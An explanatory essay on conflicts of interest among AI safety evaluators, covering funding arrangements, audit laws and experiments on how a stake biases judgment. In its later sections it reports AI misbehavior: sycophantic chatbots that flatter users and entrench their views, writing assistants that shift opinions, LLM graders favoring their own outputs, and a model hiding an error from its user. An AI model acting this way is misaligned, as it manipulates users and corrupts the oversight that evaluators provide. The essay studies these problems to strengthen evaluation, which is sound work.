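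Bak-Coleman applies a test from METR's conflict policy: whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". He asks readers to imagine oil companies whose investors fund a charity that pays for environmental inspectors. The comparison is effective as an argument about trust, but he does not identify an evaluation that a donor changed. He also discloses that he used AI extensively to build his map, so this critic of the evaluators relies on the industry's products too.

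METR's main answer is that it does not take the companies' money. In the same fundraising appeal, it said it had never accepted payment from frontier laboratories for running evaluations. At that time it was open to donations from individual laboratory employees, provided they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding, but it now refuses such donations.

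Bak-Coleman also expected people to reply that some investors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that some former employees have sold their shares. Selling shares removes a financial interest. Giving them to a charity removes the donor's personal gain, but if the charity keeps them, its grant budget still rises and falls with the developer's value.

It is also unclear which way this funding would bias an evaluator. Investors may want AI companies to prosper, but many of these donors support evaluation because they fear advanced AI. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning from the Center for Democracy & Technology that evaluators and company staff have similar ideas about risk and could form a "monoculture". Such a group might take catastrophic risks very seriously and still trust its friends' companies too much. More varied funders would help with this, but a ban on company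 money would not.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that changing these arrangements can improve audits comes from industrial plants in Gujarat, India. A 1996 court order required many plants there to commission a yearly pollution audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution and reported to the state regulator. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test an alternative, and described the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

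Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants. They randomly chose 233 for a new system and left 240 under the old one. In the new system, the researchers assigned auditors at random instead of letting the plants choose them. A common pool paid each auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit. Independent teams repeated some of the readings at a random sample of plants, a procedure known as back-checking. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended partly on how accurate these checks showed them to be.

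Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, the soot and dust in their smoke, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit.

Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully when someone other than the plant chose and paid them. This strongly supports the structural view. The auditors' training and character were the same under both systems, so replacing individual auditors would probably have changed little.

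Plants in the new system also reduced their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely readings vary. The largest reductions came from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk from the regulator.

The experiment combined random assignment, central payment from a common pool, back-checks and rewards for accuracy, so it cannot show precisely how much each contributed. Someone who copied only the central payment might get a much smaller improvement. An auditor who knows that nobody will check her readings can still make them up to avoid a trip to the factory.

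The auditors in Gujarat measured physical quantities against a numerical limit, and a second team could take the same reading soon afterwards. Some AI tests can be checked in a similar way, since an independent team could rerun a benchmark on the same version of a model and compare the scores. But no instrument can check a judgment about whether a model might deceive its developer, and two careful teams could disagree about it. Paying evaluators for accuracy would be risky for such judgments, because the payer would have to decide in advance what counts as the right answer.

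Gujarat also had many auditors who could do much the same work, but only a few organisations can evaluate the most dangerous abilities of an unreleased model. A random draw might assign a biosecurity review to cybersecurity specialists. A lottery among qualified groups would be possible, but with two or three candidates the developer could often guess which one would be chosen.

The Gujarat plants were legally required to undergo audits, so the experiment could change who chose and paid the auditors without having to create a right to enter the factories. AI evaluators mostly lack a right of access, so an independently paid evaluator might still soften a report to keep the developer's cooperation. The size of the problem in Gujarat also doesn't indicate how biased AI evaluators are, since nobody has shown that AI evaluators invent results as the Gujarat auditors did.

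### Pooled funds for AI evaluation

In July 2025, Koivula and Tlaie proposed a voluntary common fund that would select and pay assessors. Each leading AI company would contribute a share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, such as 0.05%. At the time, 0.05% came to roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, which they considered comparable to the average audit fees of large American companies. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would also rotate assessors after a set period so that none became too close to one company.

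They suggested that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, could bring the founding companies together and provide the first money. This would get the fund started quickly, but companies that join voluntarily can threaten to leave, so the people running the fund may hesitate to appoint an assessor the companies all dislike.

Kalkar and colleagues propose a law requiring companies to pay for evaluations. One public or nonprofit body would decide which organisations qualify as independent verification organisations. A separately governed fund administrator would collect the companies' fees, assign the evaluations and pay for them. Neither the companies nor the evaluators could help govern the fund.

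An organisation would bid for an evaluation by submitting a plan that listed its questions, its methods and the evidence it needed. The administrator would reject bidders that lacked the necessary skill or security before comparing costs. The company could object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but could not choose a replacement. Evaluators would be paid as they completed agreed stages. They would get no bonus for a favourable result, and none for finding more failures, because that might tempt them to exaggerate.

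The fund would also keep a reserve for repeating evaluations and investigating incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could block its use. The repeat evaluations would resemble the back-checks in Gujarat. An arbitration authority would make binding decisions on disputes about access, and evaluators could report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. A company would then gain less by withholding documents, since it could not pass because evidence was missing.

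Existing institutions offer partial precedents. American public companies pay compulsory fees to support the board that oversees their auditors, and drug companies pay fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's reviews. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about decisions on users' posts. The trust makes it harder for Meta to punish the board for a single ruling, but the board still depends on Meta choosing to replenish the money, a weakness that a legal duty to pay would avoid.

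The proposal's four authors all belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and organisations in their field could receive money from such a fund. Their interest is a reason to ask who would watch the administrator, though it does not make the design wrong. Companies that could no longer influence evaluators one at a time might lobby together for low fees or easy standards. Under the proposal, a public body would approve the budget and an outside auditor would examine the accounts every year.

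### What the new laws and agreements require

Illinois has the strongest audit requirement but leaves most of the old arrangement in place. Its Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) requires annual audits, which go further than the laws in California and New York (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). According to Kalkar and colleagues, auditors must be competent and "financially independent" of frontier companies, but the law names no authority to designate them. The developer therefore appears free to hire its own auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did.

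Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the law's revenue threshold of $500 million, $3 million is 0.6% of a year's revenue. The audit duty will at least guarantee some demand for auditors, who will no longer depend on developers volunteering.

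California's Senate Bill 813 (SB 813) lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate independent verification organisations as auditors. The governor approved it on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Kalkar and colleagues report that applicants must demonstrate "expertise, independence, and documented methods". A California Assembly analysis of an earlier version of the bill defined the audits as checks of compliance with state law or assessments under an advanced safety standard. The law does not require developers to commission an audit.

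A companion law, Assembly Bill 1405 (AB 1405), creates a public registry of AI auditors, who must register by 2029. CIO Dive reports that the law includes standards for independence, transparency and integrity. Together, the two laws could stop an unqualified or captive firm from presenting itself as a state-approved evaluator. They would do less to stop a qualified firm from favoring a client it hopes will rehire it, because a developer could still choose among the approved evaluators.

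The AI Evaluator Forum addressed that fear more directly in its open letter on embedded evaluators, published the same day as Anthropic's announcement about Accenture. The letter asks companies not to retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions and calls for funding that continues after them. Accenture would struggle to meet the letter's condition on other commercial business if its work with Claude counts as significant.

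Under the letter's proposal, embedded evaluators would have the same access as senior employees doing comparable work. They could speak directly to the company's board and publish their findings after a time-limited redaction process. More than 100 people signed, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Many other signatories lead evaluation organisations, which would benefit from secure funding and better access. The letter is not binding on any company and does not specify who would provide the funding.

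The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is also voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it commits six companies to internal controls, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent board committee. President Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

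On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their external auditors by 31 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also aim to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company will choose its own auditor within a few weeks, which leaves little time to agree on common eligibility rules.

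The accord does not define independence or explain how to handle conflicts of interest, an omission Desai (2026) criticizes in *Schellman CEO*. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance, so stricter qualifications could bring her business. Readers can still easily confirm her objection from the accord's terms, and Accenture is an example of why the definition matters.

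Free model access has no clear place in any of these arrangements. The "financially independent" requirement in the Illinois law might rule out a large standing gift of computing credits, but it would be odd if it ruled out the access an auditor needs to do the audit. The Forum's ban on rewards that depend on the findings would plausibly rule out free accounts that a developer cancels after a bad report, but not accounts that continue whatever the evaluator finds. The accord has no conflict-of-interest rule that could apply. A pooled fund could settle the matter by buying the credits itself, and the law could require the developer to give the evaluator access.

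### The case for paying evaluators well

Some payment from the industry may be better than none. METR wrote in its fundraising appeal that it needs people who might otherwise work at frontier laboratories, and that its ability to hire them depends partly on how much it raises. An evaluator who refuses all company money may have too few staff to notice a subtle problem, or may lose its best people to the companies it evaluates. Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable to support the whole field.

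Other professions accept fees from the people whose work they check. They rely on training, licences, quality reviews and the threat of losing the right to practise. Desai wants similar standards for AI, including minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent review of the assessors' work. Losing one developer may also be easier for a firm with many clients and a reputation to protect than for a nonprofit that has built its whole programme around access to three or four.

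The rating agencies and Arthur Andersen were established professionals too, so standards and reputation alone are not enough. But the Gujarat experiment supports part of this argument, because its auditors received a fee that covered the cost of careful work. They were still private firms working for money, and the main difference was that a plant could no longer reward them for a clean report.

Good pay and central selection are therefore compatible. The industry could fund evaluators generously through compulsory fees, as drug companies help fund reviews of their products, without any company choosing who receives the money. Access is harder to separate from the developer, because its engineers have to set up accounts, explain the systems and find records. An evaluator will always need some cooperation from them, but she could press harder for it if the law required the company to give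 her access and someone else had already paid her.

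## Does a stake in a product, or daily use of it, distort judgment?

American courts have disqualified judges without requiring proof that a stake in the case changed the result. Psychologists and economists can test whether a stake changes judgment by randomly assigning people different stakes and comparing their judgments. The strongest such experiments involve lawsuits and company accounts. The evidence about people who use AI is newer and harder to interpret, and very little of it concerns people who oversee AI.

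### Plaintiffs, agents and auditors

In the 1990s the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein, with several colleagues, ran experiments based on a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000 after a road accident. The researchers assigned each volunteer to a side and gave everyone the same 27 pages of case material. Each volunteer predicted what a judge had awarded after reading the same pages, with a small reward for a close guess, and then tried to negotiate a settlement. The judge had awarded $30,560. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that plaintiffs in the early experiments predicted awards almost twice as large, on average, as defendants did.

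Pairs with very different predictions also failed to settle more often, but this may be because stubborn people make extreme predictions and bargain badly. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes a 1995 version of the experiment that addressed this possibility. Some volunteers learned which side they were on before reading the case, and others only after reading it and making their predictions. In the first group 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% in the second. The researchers had expected this because they thought it was easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate afterwards. A person evaluating AI is usually in the first group's position, since she has used the product before she sees the test results.

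The size of this effect is uncertain. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Settlements were again rarer when people knew their roles first, but the difference was much smaller, and one of their statistical analyses favoured there being no effect. They still considered the replication successful, partly because volunteers who knew their roles gave more weight to the legal arguments for their own side.

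Professional auditors show a similar tendency. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms five short cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. They told half the auditors to imagine that the company had hired them, and the other half to imagine that an outside investor had hired them. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor. The difference, about 0.37 standard deviations, was modest but statistically significant. When the auditors worked out their own figures for each case, the difference was not statistically significant.

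These auditors had reasons to be careful. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had collapsed after its work for Enron, they had signed a consent form headed "Auditor independence and bias", and they had no real client to please. But the cases were deliberately difficult, and a stake probably has less influence when the rules give a clear answer.

Moore and his co-authors then tested whether people could set a role aside when they had a reason to. They recruited 112 volunteers, mostly young adults, and put them in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. All four read the same information about an invented company, and the agents advised their clients on its price. Each agent then wrote a valuation that only the experimenter would see. The agents were told to be as impartial as possible and would earn a $3 bonus for coming within $3 million of an expert panel's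 figure. The panel had valued the company at $14 million. Sellers' agents privately valued it at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

The method of payment made no significant difference to these valuations. Some agents received a share of their client's gains, some hoped for future business from the client, and some received a flat $9. Even the agents on a flat fee, who could gain only by being accurate, gave valuations biased towards their own side. With 56 agents divided among six groups, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of pay. But it suggests that removing a financial reward may leave much of the bias in place if the person still feels she is working for one side.

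The agents knew that their roles had affected them but badly underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuation of the company by about $130,000, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the experts'. In a follow-up experiment with another 112 volunteers, 57% of agents bet that their private figure was within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, and only 25% were right. These results support Justice Kennedy's doubts about a judge who examines his own motives and finds nothing wrong. They also fit the theory of "moral seduction", which Moore, Tetlock and colleagues proposed in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006) to explain why professionals often do not notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

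The follow-up experiment also varied how well agents knew their clients. Some agents never met their clients, some sat beside them and exchanged paperwork, and some talked with them for a few minutes about their home towns and hobbies. The agents who never met their clients were somewhat less biased, but the difference could have been due to chance. A few minutes of small talk creates a much weaker tie than years of friendship in a small field, so the result is weak evidence about evaluators whose friends work at AI companies.

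Forensic experts are closer to the position of an AI evaluator, because they apply a standard scale to somebody else's case. *More Than a Feelin'*, an article on settlement decisions in lawsuits, describes research in which psychological experts scored how dangerous criminal defendants were. Given the same case facts, experts who believed the prosecution had hired them gave higher scores than those who believed the defence had. Daniel Murrie and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in 2013, with 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists. Training and a published scoring guide evidently did not prevent the bias.

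### Whether people can correct for a role

Just telling people about the bias does not seem to help. In earlier work, Babcock and colleagues had warned volunteers about it, and the warning changed neither their predictions nor how often they settled. The volunteers expected the other side to be biased but thought they were immune themselves.

A larger reward for accuracy also failed to reduce bias in a study by Engel and Glöckner, which Stark and Milyavsky (2019) discuss in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*. Students played prosecutors and defence lawyers and could earn €100 for correctly predicting a court's ruling. This result is a reason to doubt that accuracy bonuses would remove bias in AI evaluators. The bonuses in Gujarat worked alongside repeat measurements and probably discouraged deliberate misreporting, which is a different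 problem.

Having people write down the weaknesses of their own side has worked better. In *Creating Convergence*, 98 business students negotiated the motorcycle case, and about half of them had to do this first. Plaintiffs' predictions exceeded defendants' by an average of $21,783 without the exercise and $4,676 with it, and the share of pairs that settled rose from 65% to 96%.

Listing the weaknesses of one's own case may not reduce bias as well outside the classroom. Stark and Milyavsky report that another research team tried it with practising lawyers in real cases and found no benefit. That team suggested that lawyers who have invested more in a case may resist the technique more strongly. In Stark and Milyavsky's own experiment, with 468 students from twelve American law schools, listing weaknesses made students' predictions of the judge's award less biased, but their views of a fair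 settlement still favoured their own side. Students who strongly disliked ambiguity were the most biased to begin with.

An evaluator's report contains both kinds of judgment. Whether a model completed a task is a question of fact, like the judge's award, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable is closer to a question of fairness. A team could ask a heavy user to write down the best case against the model before she grades it. This takes very little effort, but it would be unwise to rely on it for the final decision about risk.

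All these experiments gave people a side to argue for. An evaluator is told to be impartial from the start, so her stake may influence her less than a client influenced the agents. But her stake lasts longer than an afternoon and may be worth far more than a few dollars. The experiments establish that sincere people can be biased without knowing how much, but they cannot show whether paying for a chatbot, or using one all day, biases an evaluator in its favor.

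### Lunches and sponsored trials

Gifts from drug companies resemble free model access more closely than assigned roles do, but the evidence about them is mostly correlational. *Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for medicare beneficiaries* (DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues, 2016) compared records of company-sponsored meals with prescriptions under Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people. According to MDedge's *One meal increases odds of doctors prescribing drugs*, the study covered 279,669 physicians, and even a single meal worth less than $20 was associated with a noticeable difference in prescribing.

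The size of the difference depended on the drug. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Doctors who accept industry lunches prescribe more promoted drugs* lists the results as odds ratios, which compare the odds of choosing the promoted drug over others of its type. After one meal, the ratio was 1.18 for the statin rosuvastatin, 1.52 for the blood-pressure drug olmesartan, 1.70 for the beta-blocker nebivolol and 2.18 for the antidepressant desvenlafaxine. If a doctor would otherwise have chosen a drug for 5% of patients, a ratio of 2.18 would mean roughly 10%, and a ratio of 1.18 just under 6%. Doctors who accepted more meals, or meals costing more than $20, prescribed the promoted drugs even more often.

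DeJong and colleagues described this as an association, not cause and effect. Sales representatives may invite doctors who already like a drug, and a doctor considering a new antidepressant may go to a lunch to hear about it. The pattern with extra meals doesn't show that meals cause prescribing, since representatives have good reason to keep buying meals for the doctors who prescribe their drug most. The very narrow margins of error don't show it either, because they reflect the large number of doctors, and a large sample can give a precise estimate of a misleading association.

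The meals also came with a sales talk, so any influence could have come from the information in the talk. A developer's free tokens involve no sales representative, but they give an evaluator many more hours with the product than a lunch gives a doctor. If she grows to admire the model during those hours, the cause might be gratitude, familiarity or the model's real merits, and the correlation would look the same in each case.

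Research on industry-funded trials has a similar limitation. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a Cochrane systematic review by Andreas Lundh, Lisa Bero and colleagues, updated in 2017, drew on 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by source of funding. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer reported favourable effectiveness results 27% more often than other studies, and favourable overall conclusions 34% more often. Their conclusions also agreed less often with their results.

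Lundh and colleagues could not explain the difference by the usual signs of poor methods. Sponsored studies were about as good as others on most of these measures, and somewhat better at hiding from patients and doctors who was receiving which treatment. Sponsored research could look favourable even if every scientist were honest, because a company may pay for trials of drugs it already expects to work, compare them with a weak alternative, or leave disappointing trials unpublished.

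For AI, the review is therefore more useful as a warning about who chooses the questions than about who uses the product. A developer that decides which abilities outsiders may test has some of the same power as a drug company designing a trial. The Gujarat experiment is better evidence about payment because the researchers assigned payment arrangements at random. Studies of how FDA advisers with company ties vote have the same weakness as the studies of meals.

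Professionals may also find it hard to judge rules about gifts. Carnegie Mellon University describes a study in which Loewenstein's team asked physicians and financial planners about conflict-of-interest policies. Both groups showed motivated bias when the policy concerned their own field. Loewenstein concluded that professionals should help write their own rules but not write them alone. His conclusion is relevant to AI evaluation because the organisations that follow AEF-1 also helped to draft it.

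### Programmers who misjudged their own tools

A well-known experiment measured how well AI users could judge a tool's effect on their work. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR paid 16 programmers $150 an hour to work on software projects they had contributed to for five years on average. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each one. Most used the code editor Cursor with the Claude models of early 2025.

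Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut the time by 20%. In fact, the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

The slowdown no longer holds. In a later trial of newer tools, METR estimated that AI reduced working time by 18% for ten programmers from the original study and by 4% for 47 new ones. Both margins of error included zero, with the first group's running from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. The keenest AI users tended to avoid the trial, so the true gain was probably larger. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that recent models speed programmers up materially, unlike those of early 2025.

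People with many hours of experience could still be wrong about whether a tool had helped them at all. Fondness for AI may not explain the error. Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result, and offered to pay them for accuracy. The economists expected AI to cut the time spent on the tasks by 39%, and the machine-learning experts by 38%. Neither group had worked on the tasks, and both were further from the truth than the programmers.

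This makes ordinary misperception the likelier explanation. Some of the machine-learning experts worked at leading AI companies and might have wanted a good result, but most of the economists were academics and doctoral students, and they made almost the same prediction. Published benchmarks and earlier experiments had given everyone reason to expect a gain. The programmers may also have assumed they were working faster because the work felt easier, since some found that AI reduced the effort. They were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, so they were not simply poor judges of time.

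Misperception and motivated bias call for different remedies. If an evaluator overrates a model because she finds it pleasant to work with, a replacement who doesn't use the model may make the same mistake, as the economists did. Timing the work would then help far more than recusal. If she overrates the model because she fears losing it, measurement helps less, because she may choose the measurements that suit her. The METR trial could not fully separate these explanations because it did not vary what the programmers stood to gain.

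Overrating a model also may not make an evaluator lenient. Someone who thinks a coding agent is brilliant may recommend it too readily to a government department, but she might also give a more alarming answer than a sceptic would when asked whether the agent could carry out dangerous research on its own. Enthusiasm about a product's ability and reluctance to restrict it can therefore push a safety verdict in opposite directions.

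### Anthropic's survey of its own staff

A stake in the product and daily use of it could both have affected a survey that Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report. Its model Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the company's tests of independent work, so Anthropic relied mainly on the opinions of 16 employees. It asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. A "yes" would have been a reason for stricter safety measures.

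METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults in the employee survey. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which covers everything from impossible to nearly even odds. Staff were told at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling a higher risk level in or out, and a heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might lead people to understate what the model could do.

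Five of the 16 employees at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify what they had meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. According to METR, one of the five never directly answered the question after the follow-up. METR saw no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it had read only summaries of the conversations. But checking only the inconvenient answers can bias a result even if everyone is polite and sincere.

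METR also doubted that the employees could judge the matter accurately, citing its own trial as one reason. In its May 2026 summary, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but it based that view largely on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without any credible report of such automation.

The episode shows how much a safety decision can depend on the impressions of people who use a model at work. METR did not compare employees with different stakes, so the episode isn't evidence that equity or heavy use changed anyone's answer. METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an answer option for probabilities below 1%. Asking a few outsiders the same question would also have been informative, if they could have used the model for long enough.

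### Why surveys of users cannot settle the question

People who use AI more tend to think better of it. In METR's 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, those who used AI more, had used it longer, or worked with the coding agents Claude Code or Codex reported larger gains in the value of their work. The typical respondent thought AI had raised that value by a factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on how METR asked. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month.

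A correlation between using AI and thinking well of it has at least three possible explanations. Using AI might improve people's opinion of it. People who already like AI might use it more, and those who try a tool and dislike it tend to stop, so the remaining heavy users would look enthusiastic even if use never changed anybody's mind. Or a third factor might cause both, because AI is more useful in some jobs than in others. A programmer whose work suits the tool will use it heavily and praise it truthfully, without bias.

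METR's sampling adds to the uncertainty. Many respondents came from its staff's professional networks, and only about 2% of the people it emailed took part. METR also looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. It could inspect public work for two of them, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain.

Comparing experts with the public has the same weakness. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of American adults. Experts know more about AI, use it more and often earn their living from it. The survey cannot show which of these differences explain the gap, and people who expected AI to do harm may have chosen other careers.

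METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in the survey, which does not fit well with the idea that using a tool makes people more enthusiastic about it. People's knowledge of their own errors may matter as much as how often they use a tool. But METR did not ask its staff to judge whether a model was safe.

METR suggested a better way to measure how much people value AI, which is to take it away from some of them, chosen at random, for a month. Participants would then actually give up AI instead of imagining doing so. The experiment would also show how much a person's stake shrinks once she has found another way to work, which matters for any rule based on dependence.

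### When the product influences the person judging it

In the meals study, the drug was a product that doctors chose. A language model can also produce arguments, flattery and drafts, so its influence on a user need not depend on gratitude or habit. Experiments on this influence have the advantage of random assignment.

Flattery has received the most attention. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people discussed a personal conflict with either a flattering or a less flattering chatbot. Those who used the flattering chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and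 were more willing to use it again.

An evaluator who grades a model's advice by how good it seems may reward the model for agreeing with her. In 2025, Steve Rathje and colleagues reported three experiments on political topics, with 3,285 participants, in which short conversations with a flattering chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain. Participants tended to regard that chatbot as unbiased and to see bias in one that challenged them. If evaluators react the same way, they will find flattery hardest to notice when it agrees with their own views.

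These participants were members of the public talking about their own lives and opinions. Professional testers usually know that models flatter users, and they often test for it. That knowledge may protect them, though warnings did not protect the volunteers in the lawsuit experiments. Nobody has shown that being flattered about one subject makes a person judge the model more leniently in a safety test.

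Writing assistants can change opinions less noticeably. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Those who wrote with an AI assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side argued for that side more often, and their own views moved towards it in a survey afterwards. Sterling Williams-Ceci, with Jakesch and others, later found the same kind of shift in two experiments in which a total of 2,582 people wrote about social issues. Most participants did not notice that the suggestions were biased, and warning them before or after they wrote did not remove the effect.

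This is the most relevant evidence for an overseer who drafts her report with the model she is testing. Even if she neither likes the product nor fears losing it, a suggested sentence that calls a failure "minor" may change how she describes the failure, and perhaps what she believes about it. However, the researchers deliberately made their assistants one-sided, and the experiments do not show that commercial models favour their own makers when they help with an evaluation.

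Some users also become attached to a particular model. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some describing the change as the loss of a friend, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. The company said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, but the announcement brought new protests.

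The protests show that losing a model can matter to somebody, and that a developer may change its plans in response. They do not show how common such feelings are, because people who were indifferent had no reason to write in. They also do not show that attached users judge a model's safety badly. An evaluator who spends her days looking for a model's failures might be less attached to it than other users are, or she might know its habits so well that any replacement would seem worse. The football fans in a classic 1954 study, which Babcock and colleagues mention, also had no money at stake, but when Princeton and Dartmouth students watched the same match, each group counted fewer fouls by its own team than the other group did.

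### Models that grade themselves

Evaluators increasingly use language models as graders, and a model can favour its own work. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on summaries of news articles. Each model compared two unlabelled summaries, one of which it had written, and chose the better one. The models preferred their own summaries more than human judges thought justified, especially over summaries written by people.

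The researchers suspected that the models favoured summaries they could recognise as their own, so they trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to become better or worse at recognising their own writing. The better a model became at this, the more it favoured its own summaries. The connection remained after similar training on unrelated tasks. The researchers also put false labels on the summaries, and with one set of articles GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to the text labelled as theirs.

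A reader of the research offered a simpler explanation for part of the pattern. Two copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so one copy will often mark the other's wrong answer as correct, even if it can't recognise the answer as its own. Whether the cause is self-recognition or shared mistakes, evaluators have a reason not to let a model grade its own answers.

These models are now several generations old, and the size of the effect may be quite different in current ones. A team can easily check for the problem by having models from two developers grade the same answers and asking people to grade a sample. Recusing human users while keeping the developer's own model as the grader would make little sense.

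### An experiment on overseers

No published experiment seems to have given AI evaluators a stake in a product, or taken one away, and then measured their verdicts on its safety. The forensic experts are the closest human comparison, and METR's survey of its staff is the closest information we have about evaluators themselves. A direct test would not be very hard to run.

Researchers could recruit professional model evaluators and randomly give each one six months' free access to the best product of one of two developers. After three months, all the evaluators would grade the same set of transcripts (records of what a model did during a test), half from each developer's model. Some transcripts would contain failures that an independent panel had already identified, such as a model hiding an error from its user. Researchers could use these known failures to tell whether an evaluator had become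 more lenient or just better at spotting what happened.

The study should compare two gifts instead of comparing a gift with nothing. Nearly all evaluators already use AI, and METR's study of programmers showed that many people will refuse to take part or drop out if a study takes it away. With two developers, nobody has to give up a tool. The researchers would subtract each person's average grade for Developer B from her average grade for Developer A, which also removes the effect of her being generally strict or generous. If free access makes people grade the giver more generously, this difference should be larger among those who received A's product than among those who received B's.

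The two-gift design would also need fewer people. Suppose free access raised the grades of the giver's model by 0.3 standard deviations, slightly less than the difference between the two groups of auditors. A study comparing evaluators with and without free access would need about 350 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect. The two-gift design would need about 90 if people's grades for the two developers had a correlation of 0.5. Ninety is still a large share of a small profession, so researchers might have to include security testers and graduate students.

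Two additions would help separate the explanations. First, half the transcripts could carry the developer's name and half could be anonymous. If evaluators showed favouritism only when they saw the name, that would suggest loyalty or gratitude. If they showed it without the name, they might simply find a familiar style more convincing. Second, the researchers could tell a random half of the evaluators, truthfully, that their free access would end early if the giver's model got poor grades. This would replicate the position of someone whose verdict can remove a tool she depends on.

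Even in this experiment, three months of free access would probably create less dependence than two years of building software around one model, and a study could hardly create a friendship or a career. A finding of no difference would therefore be better evidence that ordinary users are impartial than that heavily dependent ones are. But if evaluators were lenient only when they could lose their access, an organisation would have good reason to let them keep it whatever they found. If they were lenient only when they saw the developer's name, hiding the name would be much less disruptive than recusing them.

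## Does disclosure protect the people who rely on a judgment?

An evaluator who cannot tell how far a stake has biased her can still tell her readers that she has one. Disclosure might protect them by making her more careful, because she knows they will look for bias, or by letting them correct for the bias themselves. Cain explains in a doctoral dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, that to make this correction people have to estimate how far the stake influenced the adviser and then remove that influence from their own judgment. They must also correct for any harm the disclosure itself does.

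### Advice about jars of coins

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes an experiment in which 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University acted as advisers or listeners. Advisers could examine six jars of coins closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for each. A listener read one adviser's suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and guessed its value.

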